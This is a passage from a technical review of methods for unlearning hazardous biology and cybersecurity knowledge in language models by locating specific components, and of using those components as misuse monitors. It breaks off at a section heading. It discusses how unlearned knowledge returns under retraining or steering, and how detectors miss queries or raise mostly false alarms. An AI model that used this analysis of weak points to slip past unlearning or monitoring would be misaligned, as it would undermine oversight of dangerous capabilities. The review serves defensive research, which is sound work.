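Some methods score parts of the network directly instead of SAE features. Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, score attention heads, which move information between tokens, and filters, which are essentially the neurons of the feed-forward layers. Their method, MAPE-Unlearn, updates the modules with the highest scores and freezes the rest, typically 90%. One version of the score is

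importance = gradient on the forget set + ½ × Fisher information on the retain set

The gradient measures how the model's error on the forget set changes as the module's output is scaled up or down. The Fisher information, roughly an average squared gradient, measures how sensitive the model's performance on the retain set is to the same scaling.

Because of the plus sign, a module that matters for harmless text scores higher, whereas Tau or an importance ratio would give it a lower score. The score therefore doesn't measure specificity. This makes sense for Bao and colleagues' purpose, which is to choose modules to adjust while keeping the error on the retain set low, but a high score would be a poor reason to delete a module.

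For hazardous knowledge, they use a version derived from a different goal, raising the error on the forget set. They tested it on Zephyr-7B with three existing unlearning methods. The original model scored 64.7% on the WMDP biology questions, 44.5% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and 58.5% on MMLU.

| Unlearning method | Modules updated | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
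| Gradient ascent | All | 26.8% | 33.0% | 40.8% |
| Gradient ascent | Selected | 27.3% | 31.9% | 41.5% |
| Gradient difference | All | 33.7% | 37.1% | 45.3% |
| Gradient difference | Selected | 32.4% | 36.3% | 45.6% |
| Negative preference optimisation | All | 45.4% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| Negative preference optimisation | Selected | 44.5% | 39.0% | 49.3% |

Selecting modules raised MMLU accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, while the unlearning itself lowered it by 9 to 17 points. Selecting modules only by the size of the gradient on the forget set did about as well. Li and colleagues' RMU cut Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy to 31.2% and lowered MMLU accuracy by only about one point, without searching for components. The unlearning procedure therefore seems to matter much more here than the selection. The hazardous-knowledge results also don't include a comparison with randomly chosen modules, which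 would show whether the score adds anything to the benefit of changing fewer weights.

Selective synaptic dampening is closer to a specificity score. It estimates how important each weight is for the forget set and for the retain set, then shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set. Muhamed and colleagues included it as a baseline in their biology test. On questions that the original model always answered correctly, accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.4%. They searched only settings that kept at least 99% of the model's MMLU accuracy, so stronger settings may have removed more knowledge but lowered MMLU accuracy further.

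### How much knowledge the SAE methods removed

The table shows ordinary accuracy on WMDP questions before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Model | Retain set | Hazardous subject | WMDP accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping five features | Gemma-2-2B | Biology | Biology | 58.6% → 29.9% | 57.1% → 55.2% |
| Clamping a refusal feature | Gemma-2-2B | Biology | Biology | 58.6% → 27.2% | 57.1% → 53.5% |
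| CRISP | Llama-3.1-8B | Biology | Biology | 68.3% → 30.9% | 61.2% → 60.3% |
| CRISP | Gemma-2-2B | Biology | Biology | 55.3% → 29.7% | 46.3% → 46.3% |
| CRISP | Llama-3.1-8B | Computing | Cybersecurity | 41.0% → 29.4% | 61.2% → 58.9% |
| CRISP | Gemma-2-2B | Computing | Cybersecurity | 33.9% → 27.3% | 46.3% → 46.3% |
| Subspace projection | Gemma-2-2B, chat version | WikiText | Cybersecurity | 37.6% → 23.9% | 56.8% → 55.6% |

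All these methods bring accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, with a modest loss of general knowledge. The MMLU columns are not fully comparable, since Khoriaty and colleagues average only four subjects. Differences near 25% also mean little. Wang and colleagues report 27.1% for RMU and 23.9% for subspace projection, but the standard error on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions is about one point, and a score below 25% does not mean the knowledge is better hidden than at 25%.

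Muhamed and colleagues' figures look more dramatic because they use only the questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 522 of the 1,273 biology questions, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 29.6% with their guardrails, 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with Farrell and colleagues' method, while accuracy on 305 MMLU questions chosen the same way stayed at about 99% for all three.

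Most of these comparisons change the selection rule and the intervention together. Muhamed and colleagues also tested the selection rule alone, keeping Farrell and colleagues' way of clamping features. On average, selecting by the squared-activation ratio gave 8% lower accuracy on the biology questions than selecting by frequency, with similar MMLU accuracy. This is the most direct evidence here that the selection rule matters, though the two rules differ in both how they measure response and the order in which they filter features.

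Unlearning can give poor results even when the selection is good. Wang and colleagues steered a model with a single feature related to cyber threats. At the weaker of two strengths, MMLU accuracy fell from 56.8% to 35.8%, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 43.8% to zero. Their formula adds the feature's direction to the model's activations whether or not the feature is active, so even a perfectly specific feature could cause this damage.

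How well unlearning works also depends on the layer. Wang and colleagues tried six of Gemma's 26 layers and found that unlearning was strongest at layer 3 and grew progressively weaker in deeper layers. Karvonen and colleagues found unlearning scores near zero for the deepest layers they tested in two Gemma models. A feature in a late layer could therefore have an excellent specificity score and still be useless for unlearning.

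Finally, choosing a method's settings on the test questions can make it look better than it is. SAEBench tries 16 combinations of threshold, number of features and clamping strength for each SAE, then reports the lowest hazard accuracy among those that keep MMLU accuracy above 99%, so the reported score will be partly luck. Ashuach and colleagues avoid this by choosing settings on half the questions and testing on the other half.

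The risk is greater if a method also uses the questions to locate components. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) therefore divides each WMDP subject into four parts. It uses 20% of the questions to locate parameters, 30% to estimate the directions that represent the capability, 30% to make the unlearning harder to undo, and the last 20% only for the final test. The disadvantage is that the test is small. Chemistry has 408 questions, which leaves about 82 for testing and gives a standard error of nearly five percentage points when accuracy is at chance.

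### What the retain set should contain

With WikiText as the retain set, almost any biology feature looks hazardous. Component B, which is also active on 11% of general virology tokens, has a two-group Tau of 0.92 against WikiText but 0.08 against general virology. Component C has a Tau of 1 in both comparisons.

Muhamed and colleagues' results suggest that this is a practical problem. In one experiment, they chose features without a forget or retain set, by searching a public catalogue of feature descriptions for "Biology". With the top 20 features and a suitable threshold for flagging queries, their method still outperformed RMU and Farrell and colleagues' method on WMDP biology. Features for biology in general were enough to do well on the benchmark. The test of retained knowledge could not reveal the damage to general biology knowledge, because it covered history, geography, computer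 science and human ageing. SAEBench uses the same four subjects, so a method that removed nearly all of a model's biology knowledge could get an excellent score.

CRISP is a better test of whether unlearning can separate expert-level virology from general biology, because its forget set contains the first and its retain set contains the second. Ashuach and colleagues then test the model on school and college biology.

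| Model | Before unlearning | RMU | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.3% | 48.8% | 54.5% |

CRISP kept much more ordinary biology than RMU did, while removing slightly more hazardous knowledge from Llama and slightly less from Gemma. But the multiple-choice questions miss some of the damage. When Ashuach and colleagues asked the models to write about subjects such as genetics and infection, a language model rated Llama's fluency at 1.24 out of 2 before CRISP and 0.77 after it. (RMU was worse, at 0.56.)

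General biology may also be too distant from the hazard. If 5% of a biology retain set is virology and Component B never responds to the rest, B would be active on about 0.55% of the retain tokens, low enough to pass SAEBench's looser threshold. Ashuach and colleagues don't report accuracy on virology separately, even though Li and colleagues found some of RMU's largest losses there.

I haven't found an experiment that compares the results of selecting features with WikiText and with biology texts on the same model. Khoriaty and colleagues come close, but they used biology texts to select features for their own method and WikiText to train the RMU models they compared it with. They concede that this may slightly inflate their method's score on subjects that touch on biology.

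RMU works better when the forget and retain sets are clearly different, because its two training goals conflict when the texts are similar. Selecting features doesn't create this conflict, since it only measures responses. A researcher could therefore select features with a near-neighbour corpus and still train with a more distant one, such as WikiText.

Similar texts don't always prevent unlearning, either. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects whole activations instead of selecting features, and uses the retain corpus released with WMDP. It cut Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%.

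Evidence from harmless subjects is also encouraging. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on BBC news articles, then tried to remove its knowledge of some articles while keeping its knowledge of others. Their guardrails cut the model's knowledge score from 29.5 to 0.4 on the articles to be removed, but only from 26.8 to 25.7 on the articles to be kept. Style can't easily explain this difference, because both groups came from the same source and are written in the same style. However, the model had only recently learned these articles, and knowledge from its original training may be harder to separate.

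Hatua and colleagues likewise use other invented authors as the retain set when they unlearn one author. They divide the increase in prediction error on the target author by the increase on the others, so a value of 1 means the error rose equally on both.

| Model | SAE with about 4,000 features | SAE with about 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.55 | 3.48 |
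| GPT-2 Large | 1.08 | 5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.08 | 6.06 |

In the two largest models, bigger SAEs made it much easier to harm performance on one author's text without harming it on the others'. The features active on the two sets also overlapped less. For GPT-2 Large, the Jaccard index among the 2,048 features with the largest differences in mean activation fell from 0.90 to 0.47. In GPT-2 Small, however, the overlap rose to nearly 1.

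Part of the advantage may come from changing a smaller share of the SAE. The largest intervention weakens 500 features, which is 12% of the smallest SAE but less than 1% of the largest. The ratio also doesn't show how much the model forgot, since error increases of 0.06 and 0.01 give the same value as increases of 0.6 and 0.1.

For hazardous biology, the retain texts should include general virology, scored separately from the rest. If virology is a tenth of a pooled retain set that is otherwise Wikipedia, Component B is active on 2% of the tokens and still has a Tau of 0.83.

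## Whether a specific component carries the capability

A high specificity score shows only that a component responds selectively. Changing that component will unlearn hazardous knowledge only if the model depends on the component when it uses the knowledge, and if the change removes the knowledge instead of hiding it. Ablation can test the first condition, and attempts to recover the knowledge can test the second.

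The invented model below answers 60% of hazardous questions and 70% of ordinary virology questions correctly. Components P, Q and R respond only to hazardous text, so each has a Tau of 1. B is the general virology component from the opening example.

| Switched off | Hazardous questions | Virology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 70% |
| P | 60% | 70% |
| Q | 59% | 70% |
| R | 59% | 70% |
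| Q and R together | 32% | 69% |
| B | 35% | 48% |

Nothing in the model uses P's output. Q and R carry the same information, so the model can lose either one but not both. Removing B alone does the most damage because the model uses it for both kinds of question. A researcher who switched off one component at a time would conclude that the most specific components matter least.

### Ablating selective units

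Morcos and colleagues reported similar results in 2018, using a selectivity index that ranks components exactly as Tau does. They set individual units of image classifiers to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the network's error rose. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information predicted the damage no better than selectivity did.

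Part of this could be because they measured error over all classes together, which hides damage to a single class. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and losing one unit cuts accuracy on one of them from 80% to zero, overall accuracy falls by only 0.08 percentage points. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a follow-up in which Bolei Zhou and colleagues (2018) looked at classes separately. Ablating class-selective units impaired particular classes, though not always the class the unit preferred, and gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. An ablation test for hazardous knowledge should therefore report the damage to hazardous questions and to each near-neighbour subject separately.

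The effect of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the original activation. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, so two studies that use different replacement values may produce different results for the same component.

Results for language are also mixed. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ablated a well-known neuron that tracks sentiment and got equivocal results.

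### Copies of the same information

Some training methods encourage copies like Q and R. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, so information stored in only one unit is often unavailable. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network with enough capacity could compensate by copying the information into several units, but would make no more copies than the dropout rate required.

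In networks trained with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, accuracy on the training data hardly fell until the share of units removed reached roughly the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels. An ablation experiment that removes too few units could therefore find no effect even though the network depends heavily on the units being tested.

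The remedy is to remove components together, but there are too many combinations to test them all. A shortlist of 100 components contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A practical compromise is to remove the top component, then the top five, the top ten and so on, and compare the damage each time with that from removing random sets of the same size. Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad and colleagues (2018) confirmed that selectivity was a poor guide when they removed single units, but got results suggesting it was beneficial when they removed units cumulatively.

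Shared components like B cause the opposite error, because ablating them does so much damage that they seem to hold the hazardous knowledge. The virology column shows that this damage is not specific to hazardous knowledge. Removing B lowers the invented model's score by 25 points on hazardous questions and 22 on virology, while removing Q and R together lowers the scores by 28 and 1.

### Training a network to be less selective

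Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit it learned to work with. Leavitt and Morcos asked whether networks need selective units at all, and added a term to the training objective:

loss = classification error + selectivity penalty

penalty = −α × mean selectivity of the units

Training minimises the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it fell when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by only about two percentage points when selectivity dropped by a factor of 20.

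Encouraging selectivity was harmful at every strength they tried. On Tiny ImageNet, the strongest setting cut accuracy to about 25%.

Selectivity might have shifted from single units to combinations of units, which SAEs are used to find. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, although their selectivity changed little in the last two layers before the output.

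This is good evidence that an image classifier *can* work without very selective units, but much weaker evidence about a model trained in the usual way, which may have learned to depend on them. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complain more broadly that researchers too often assume a neuron's properties matter to the network without checking.

### Skill neurons

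Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, ran such a check on RoBERTa, a language model with 110 million parameters. They used seven classification tasks, including judging whether a film review is positive. For each task, they left the model's weights unchanged and trained soft prompts, which are artificial tokens placed before the text.

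They then scored each neuron by how well it could do the task alone. The neuron's prediction is positive if its activation on a soft prompt is above its average, and negative otherwise. The score, called predictivity, is the accuracy of these predictions. An accuracy of 10% counts as 90%, since reversing the predictions would make them right 90% of the time. On one set of film reviews, the best single neuron reached 91.6%, almost the same as the whole model with soft prompts, which reached 91.8%.

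To test whether the model needed these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to a growing share of neurons, starting with the most predictive. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much faster than when they disturbed neurons in random order. When they ranked neurons by the selectivity index instead, the chosen neurons were no more important than random ones.

This result applies equally to Tau. Hidden copies are a less likely explanation here, because the noise affected many neurons at once.

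The index may have done so badly for two reasons. First, it compares averages, while predictivity, like the AUC, depends on how cleanly individual texts separate. Second, RoBERTa's activations can be slightly negative, which makes the index unreliable. For example, averages of 0.02 and −0.01 give an index of 3 on a scale that should end at 1, so a barely active neuron could rank first. SAE features would avoid the second problem but not the first.

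The experiment concerns labels within a task, such as positive and negative, rather than knowledge of a subject. It still suggests that a search for hazardous components should include a score based on individual documents. Ablating every neuron separately would be more direct, but Wang and colleagues rule it out because it takes too much computation, so a score that takes less has to produce the shortlist.

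### Storing knowledge in known weights

None of these researchers knew where their networks had stored the relevant information. They couldn't get an answer key from an existing localization method either, because that would only show whether two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by choosing the location before the model learned anything. Their procedure has four steps:

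1. Divide 1,200 invented people into six groups, and assign each group its own random 5% of the model's eligible weights. (The input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two blocks are not eligible.)
2. Continue training an existing model on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text updates all the weights, but text about a person updates only the weights assigned to that person's group.
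3. Keep the people whose details the model can now recite. For each kind of detail, such as email addresses, 100 people from three of the groups form the forget set. The retain set is 100 people from the other three groups, with a different kind of detail.
4. Run an unlearning method and compare the weights it changes with the 15% that belong to the forget groups.

*Localization precision* is an AUC, the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' 15% changed more during unlearning than a random weight from elsewhere. Boglioni and colleagues measured change in several ways, including whether unlearning reversed what training had done to the weight, and reported each method's best result.

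Boglioni and colleagues tested three published methods. SimNPO adjusts weights throughout the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. AlphaEdit rewrites matrices in a few early and middle layers, following earlier work that traced factual recall to such layers. MemFlex uses gradients to choose the modules in which the forget and retain data differ. They compared these methods with an oracle, a simple method that raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, but is allowed to change only the correct 15% of weights.

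The table below shows the results for email addresses. Recall is the share of tokens in the supposedly forgotten answers that the model still got right.

| Model | Method | Localization precision | Recall of forgotten answers | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | +0.1 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | −1.5 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | −1.8 |
| 1B | Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | −1.2 |
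| 7B | AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| 7B | Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

For all four kinds of personal detail and both models, SimNPO scored between 0.512 and 0.516, and the other two published methods never exceeded 0.501. Yet on the 7B model, MemFlex matched the oracle's recall and MMLU results, so a good score on the forget set is not evidence that a method changed the weights that store the knowledge.

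### How much came back

Boglioni and colleagues next tried to recover the forgotten data. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other people it had memorised, then made 200 attempts to extract the forgotten details and counted how many of the 100 people had details leak at least once.

For email addresses, the attack recovered large parts of the forget set after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less after SimNPO, and least after the oracle. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, even though SimNPO's precision was near chance. The 7B model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, which Boglioni and colleagues treat as an unexplained exception. The 7B model also leaked much less than the 1B model overall, and they can't say whether it is more robust or whether their simple attack works badly at that size.

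They conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. The email results support this, but the oracle differs from the other methods in its training objective as well as its location. A better control would apply the oracle's objective to the wrong 15% of the weights. If that control leaked more than the oracle, location would be the likely reason.

### What an AUC near 0.5 means

An AUC near 0.5 usually means that a method changed weights indiscriminately, but a very selective method could get the same score. Suppose a method changes a fraction f of the correct weights and nothing else. The unchanged weights inside and outside the target tie, and ties count as half, so

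AUC = f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2

With f at 3%, the AUC is 0.515, the same as SimNPO's. SimNPO updates weights all over the model, so its score does indicate poor targeting. AlphaEdit and MemFlex edit only certain components, so Boglioni and colleagues also calculated each method's precision within those components and found it no better. By the same formula, the oracle's AUC of 0.915 corresponds to an f of 0.83. It falls short of 1 apparently because at least a sixth of the weights the oracle was allowed to change stayed the same.

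A more serious limitation is that LACUNA cannot test whether a specificity score selects the right component. The assigned weights are scattered at random, so about 15% of the eligible weights in every neuron belong to the forget groups. Boglioni and colleagues also tried assigning whole neurons and attention heads to each group. The models memorised about as much, but the team used scattered weights for the unlearning tests because they work for any architecture. Assigning whole neurons would make a much fairer test of Tau and similar scores. A researcher could calculate each neuron's response to the forget set and several retain sets, rank the neurons by score, and check the ranking against the neurons assigned to the forget groups.

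### The dispute over localization

Boglioni and colleagues cite two earlier studies that cast doubt on localization. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that success in editing facts did not depend on changing the parameters that localization methods had picked out, and Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same for unlearning.

The oracle's success is compatible with the results of Hase, Lee and their colleagues, who tested locations that a method had *estimated*, while the oracle received the true ones. If the estimates are poor, targeting them shouldn't help. Boglioni and colleagues also cite Chang and colleagues (2024), who found that attribution picks out largely the same neurons for different memorised passages, which suggests that the estimates are often too general.

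An edit can also suppress an answer without changing the place that stores it, for example by changing a later layer that turns the stored information into words. Editing or unlearning can then succeed almost anywhere in the network, as judged by the model's answers. This would explain both the earlier findings and MemFlex's good results on the 7B model. It also means that an edit's success or failure can't establish whether the edited component carries the capability.

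*Where, What, and How to Forget* interprets the work of Lee and colleagues more narrowly, as showing that parameters other than the attributed ones can also produce forgetting. On that interpretation, a well-chosen location could still be better than a random one.

### From invented people to hazardous biology

LACUNA's test is easier than the real problem in two ways. An email address is an isolated fact that a model can lose without losing anything else, whereas hazardous biology depends on concepts that ordinary virology also needs. The training mixture also contained 1.4 billion tokens about the invented people and 2 billion tokens of questions and answers, or nearly three million tokens per person, while knowledge of a dangerous technique might come from only a few papers.

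The forget and retain sets also contained different kinds of detail, such as email addresses in one and phone numbers in the other. Boglioni and colleagues chose this arrangement because some methods unlearned poorly when both sets contained the same kind. AlphaEdit could not separate the two sets when the questions had the same format, and stronger settings damaged both almost equally. The near-neighbour problem thus appeared again, even though the two sets were in different weights.

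In another way, the test is harder, because it scatters the knowledge over random weights. If knowledge in ordinary models gathers in certain neurons or layers, component scores could find it more easily. But it might also be more spread out than in the test. When Boglioni and colleagues assigned only 1% or 2% of the weights to each group, neither model memorised the details well enough to use, and even at 5% the models memorised less than they did without restrictions. The researchers acknowledge that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized.

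The oracle's result therefore shows what a method could achieve if knowledge were confined to known weights, but not that hazardous knowledge is confined this way. The warning about output tests is safer to generalize, since a method can miss the right weights in this setting and still look successful.

### Locating components by intervention

*Where, What, and How to Forget* studies hazardous knowledge that models learned naturally. Its method, LOCUS, looks for components by changing activations and measuring the effect on the answer. Each hazardous question has a harmless control with the same topic and structure and roughly the same length. A language model writes the controls, automatic filters reject poor ones, and people inspect a random 10% of those accepted.

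For each part of the network, LOCUS makes two swaps:

- **Necessity:** run the hazardous question, but replace the part's activation with its activation on the harmless version. The score is how far the model's preference for the correct answer falls.
- **Sufficiency:** run the harmless question with the activation from the hazardous one. The score is how far the same preference rises.

The causal score is the sum of the two changes. If a swap lowers the preference for the correct answer from 3.0 to 1.8 on the hazardous question, and the reverse swap raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 on the harmless one, the score is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6. A part with the same activation on both questions scores 0, however active it is, so the matched question controls for general activity, as a near-neighbour corpus does.

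Testing every part would take too long, so LOCUS starts with whole layers, keeps the top 20%, and repeats the test on the attention and feed-forward blocks inside them, then on individual weight matrices. Within the remaining matrices, it scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, and usually edits the top 1%. The causal evidence therefore covers nothing smaller than a matrix, and the choice of single weights relies on attribution.

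The influence was concentrated, but not in one place. Depending on the model, the top 20% of modules accounted for 47–58% of the total causal effect. On Qwen3-8B, where average accuracy on the three WMDP subjects was 62.1%, widening the edit brought diminishing returns:

| Share of weights LOCUS could edit | WMDP accuracy | General ability retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53.7% | not given |
| 1% | 41.2% | 96.1% |
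| 5% | 38.8% | 91.8% |

LOCUS also passes the control that LACUNA's oracle lacks. Making the same intervention on an equal number of randomly chosen modules generally reduced WMDP accuracy much less. The gap narrowed as the number of modules grew, as expected, because larger random sets include more of the relevant modules. This is the best evidence here that location matters for natural hazardous knowledge, at least when the edit is small.

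The edits were also specific to their subject. Targeting biology on Qwen3-8B cut biology accuracy from 64.8% to 37.8%, while cybersecurity fell only from 61.7% to 61.2% and chemistry from 59.9% to 59.3%. But these subjects are much further apart than hazardous and ordinary virology. The tests of retained ability use broad benchmarks, so they don't show whether matched questions protected similar harmless knowledge.

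With its chosen settings, LOCUS retained 95.8% of Qwen3-8B's general ability. Gradient ascent on the whole model reportedly retained 87.4% at similar WMDP accuracy, but that figure is supposed to be the average of five benchmark results and is higher than all of them. Their actual average is about 79%. LOCUS's advantage may therefore be larger than the paper states, although the discrepancy is also a reason to wait for a replication.

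LOCUS doesn't remove the knowledge completely. After LOCUS, Qwen3-8B still averaged 38.9% on WMDP, so it kept more than a third of its advantage over guessing. The researchers then tried to restore the lost capability by steering the model's activations towards it and by briefly retraining the model on the hazardous subject. Some of the capability returned under every removal method they compared. Recovery was generally slower with LOCUS, but accuracy still rose substantially with more retraining, and the researchers say that LOCUS delays recovery without preventing it.

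### Combining specificity with effect

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) combine a specificity score and an intervention in a single number. Their method, Neural FOXP2, looks for SAE features that make a model answer in Hindi or Spanish instead of English. It uses the same sentences in each language, so that differences in subject cancel out. For Hindi, the calculation is:

selectivity = (mean activation on Hindi − mean activation on English) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

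effect = rise in the probability of Hindi over English words per unit added to the feature

score = selectivity × effect

Negative values of selectivity or effect count as 0. A feature with a selectivity of 3 and no effect scores 0, while one with a selectivity of 0.5 and an effect of 0.02 scores 0.01. Multiplying the two removes components like P, which respond to the right text but have no effect, and features that promote Hindi words without responding specifically to Hindi.

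Adding activation shows that a feature can push the model towards Hindi, but not that the model needs the feature, so Saha and colleagues propose ablation as a separate test. Their formula compares the untouched model with one that uses the SAE's imperfect reconstruction plus the added activation, so some of the measured effect could come from reconstruction errors unrelated to the feature. Comparing the reconstruction with and without the added activation would avoid this.

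For hazardous knowledge, the effect could be how much ablation hurts performance on hazardous questions minus how much it hurts performance on virology. In the invented model at the start, this gives 3 for B and 27 for Q and R together. Q and R would each score only 1 if ablated alone, so the ablation should cover groups of similar features as well as single ones. A specificity score would still be useful for narrowing tens of thousands of features to a list short enough to test.

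### Confining knowledge during training

Developers could avoid searching for the component by deciding in advance which weights will store the knowledge. During training, text with a certain label updates only certain weights, which the developer can later delete or change. Cloud and colleagues (2024) call this technique gradient routing, and Shilov and colleagues (2025) study it as a way to remove capabilities. Boglioni and colleagues used it to build LACUNA and suggest that it may be preferable to unlearning when a model has to train on sensitive data.

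However, the developer needs to label the hazardous text before training. In LACUNA, unlabelled text updates every weight, so knowledge from a dangerous paper that the labelling missed could end up anywhere in the model. The developer also has to decide which weights ordinary virology text should update. If it updates all of them, deleting the reserved weights could damage the model's knowledge of ordinary virology. If it shares the hazardous label, deletion would remove that knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge.

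## Using located components to monitor a model

A component used for monitoring only has to signal the hazard, so Component P from the last section's invented model could work well as an alarm even though the model never uses P's output.

Monitoring is more demanding than unlearning in other ways. A monitor has to catch most hazardous queries, which a high specificity score doesn't guarantee. If a component fires in one hazardous document out of 100 and never on anything else, its Tau is 1, but it misses 99% of the hazardous documents. And because hazardous queries are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

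The developer also has to decide whether the alarm should signal a harmful request or a harmful answer. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier on a Llama model's activations to recognise harmful requests and another to predict harmful answers. When a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused, the request classifier gave a score of 0.998 and the answer classifier gave 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful and the answer wasn't. Hazard corpora made of research papers don't closely resemble either requests or answers, so components selected on them still need testing on realistic conversations.

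### The guardrails' detection rule

Dynamic SAE Guardrails, the unlearning method of Muhamed and colleagues, contains a detector, because it intervenes only on queries that look hazardous. After selecting features by their squared activations (20 of them in the main biology test), it works as follows:

1. Mark each token on which at least one selected feature has a positive activation.
2. Calculate the share of the text's tokens that are marked.
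3. Do this for every text in the retain set, which is WikiText, and use the 95th percentile as the threshold.
4. Flag a query if its share is above the threshold.

For example, if 10 of a query's 40 tokens activate a selected feature, its share is 25%. If 95% of the WikiText passages have shares of 8% or less, the rule flags the query.

Using a share instead of a count helps the threshold transfer from long articles to short questions. Muhamed and colleagues compared the two using the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Shares made the harmless MMLU questions look more like WikiText (a distance of 0.38, compared with 0.88 for counts) and the hazardous biology questions look less like it (0.90, compared with 0.41 for counts).

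Length still matters, because the share of tokens that activate a feature varies more in short texts. If each token of a harmless text has an independent 5% chance of activating a feature, the chance that more than 10% of tokens activate it is 7.5% for a 20-token query and below 0.2% for a 200-token text.

The distances don't determine the error rates at the threshold. With a distance of 0.38, the rule could flag anywhere from none to 43% of the MMLU questions. Muhamed and colleagues say the false-positive rate after transfer needs separate evaluation. We can make a rough estimate of the error rates from their accuracy figures if we assume that the model guesses on flagged questions and answers the rest as before. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 100% to 29.6%, which implies the rule flagged about 94% of them. Accuracy on the harmless questions fell to 99.3%, which implies a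 false-positive rate of about 0.9%.

Both estimates probably make the method look better than it is, because Muhamed and colleagues chose its settings using these questions. The second estimate is also based on about two wrong answers out of 305, both on human ageing, the subject closest to biology.

Khoriaty and colleagues use a more sensitive trigger that fires when any selected feature exceeds a small activation threshold. A rule like this would flag long texts too often if it were used as an alarm for whole texts. If one harmless token in 1,000 sets it off, it would flag 2% of 20-token queries but 63% of 1,000-token documents.

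### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of hazardous queries and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). If one query in 10,000 is hazardous, a million queries include 100 hazardous ones, of which the monitor flags 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless queries. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

In general, if r is the share of queries that are hazardous, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

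share of alarms that are right = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

With r at 1 in 10,000 and d at 95%, the result depends almost entirely on f:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per million queries | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

With a false-positive rate of 1%, raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

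On a benchmark with equal numbers of hazardous and harmless queries, the same monitor would look excellent because 99% of its alarms would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore warns that F1, a common score that combines this percentage with the detection rate, is a poor guide to how a monitor performs in use. For this monitor, F1 would fall from 0.97 on the benchmark to 0.02 in deployment. The paper instead sets the threshold using only harmless traffic, as the guardrails do.

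It also points out a limit on how low the false-positive rate can go. If 0.5% of harmless queries get the highest possible score, any threshold low enough to flag any query will flag all of those. The guardrails' rule could have this problem, since a harmless two-word query such as "viral replication" might reach a share of 100%.

A monitor whose alarms are mostly false can still be useful as a first stage. In the example, about one flagged query in 106 is hazardous, compared with one in 10,000 overall, so a slower and more accurate check could be run on only the flagged 1%. Anthropic estimates that using its Claude 3.5 Haiku model to screen all traffic to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Screening only 1% would add roughly 0.25%. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, 47% of the final alarms would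 be correct. But both stages would probably misclassify the same virology questions, so the real figure could be much lower.

### What AUC, Tau and SPECS leave out

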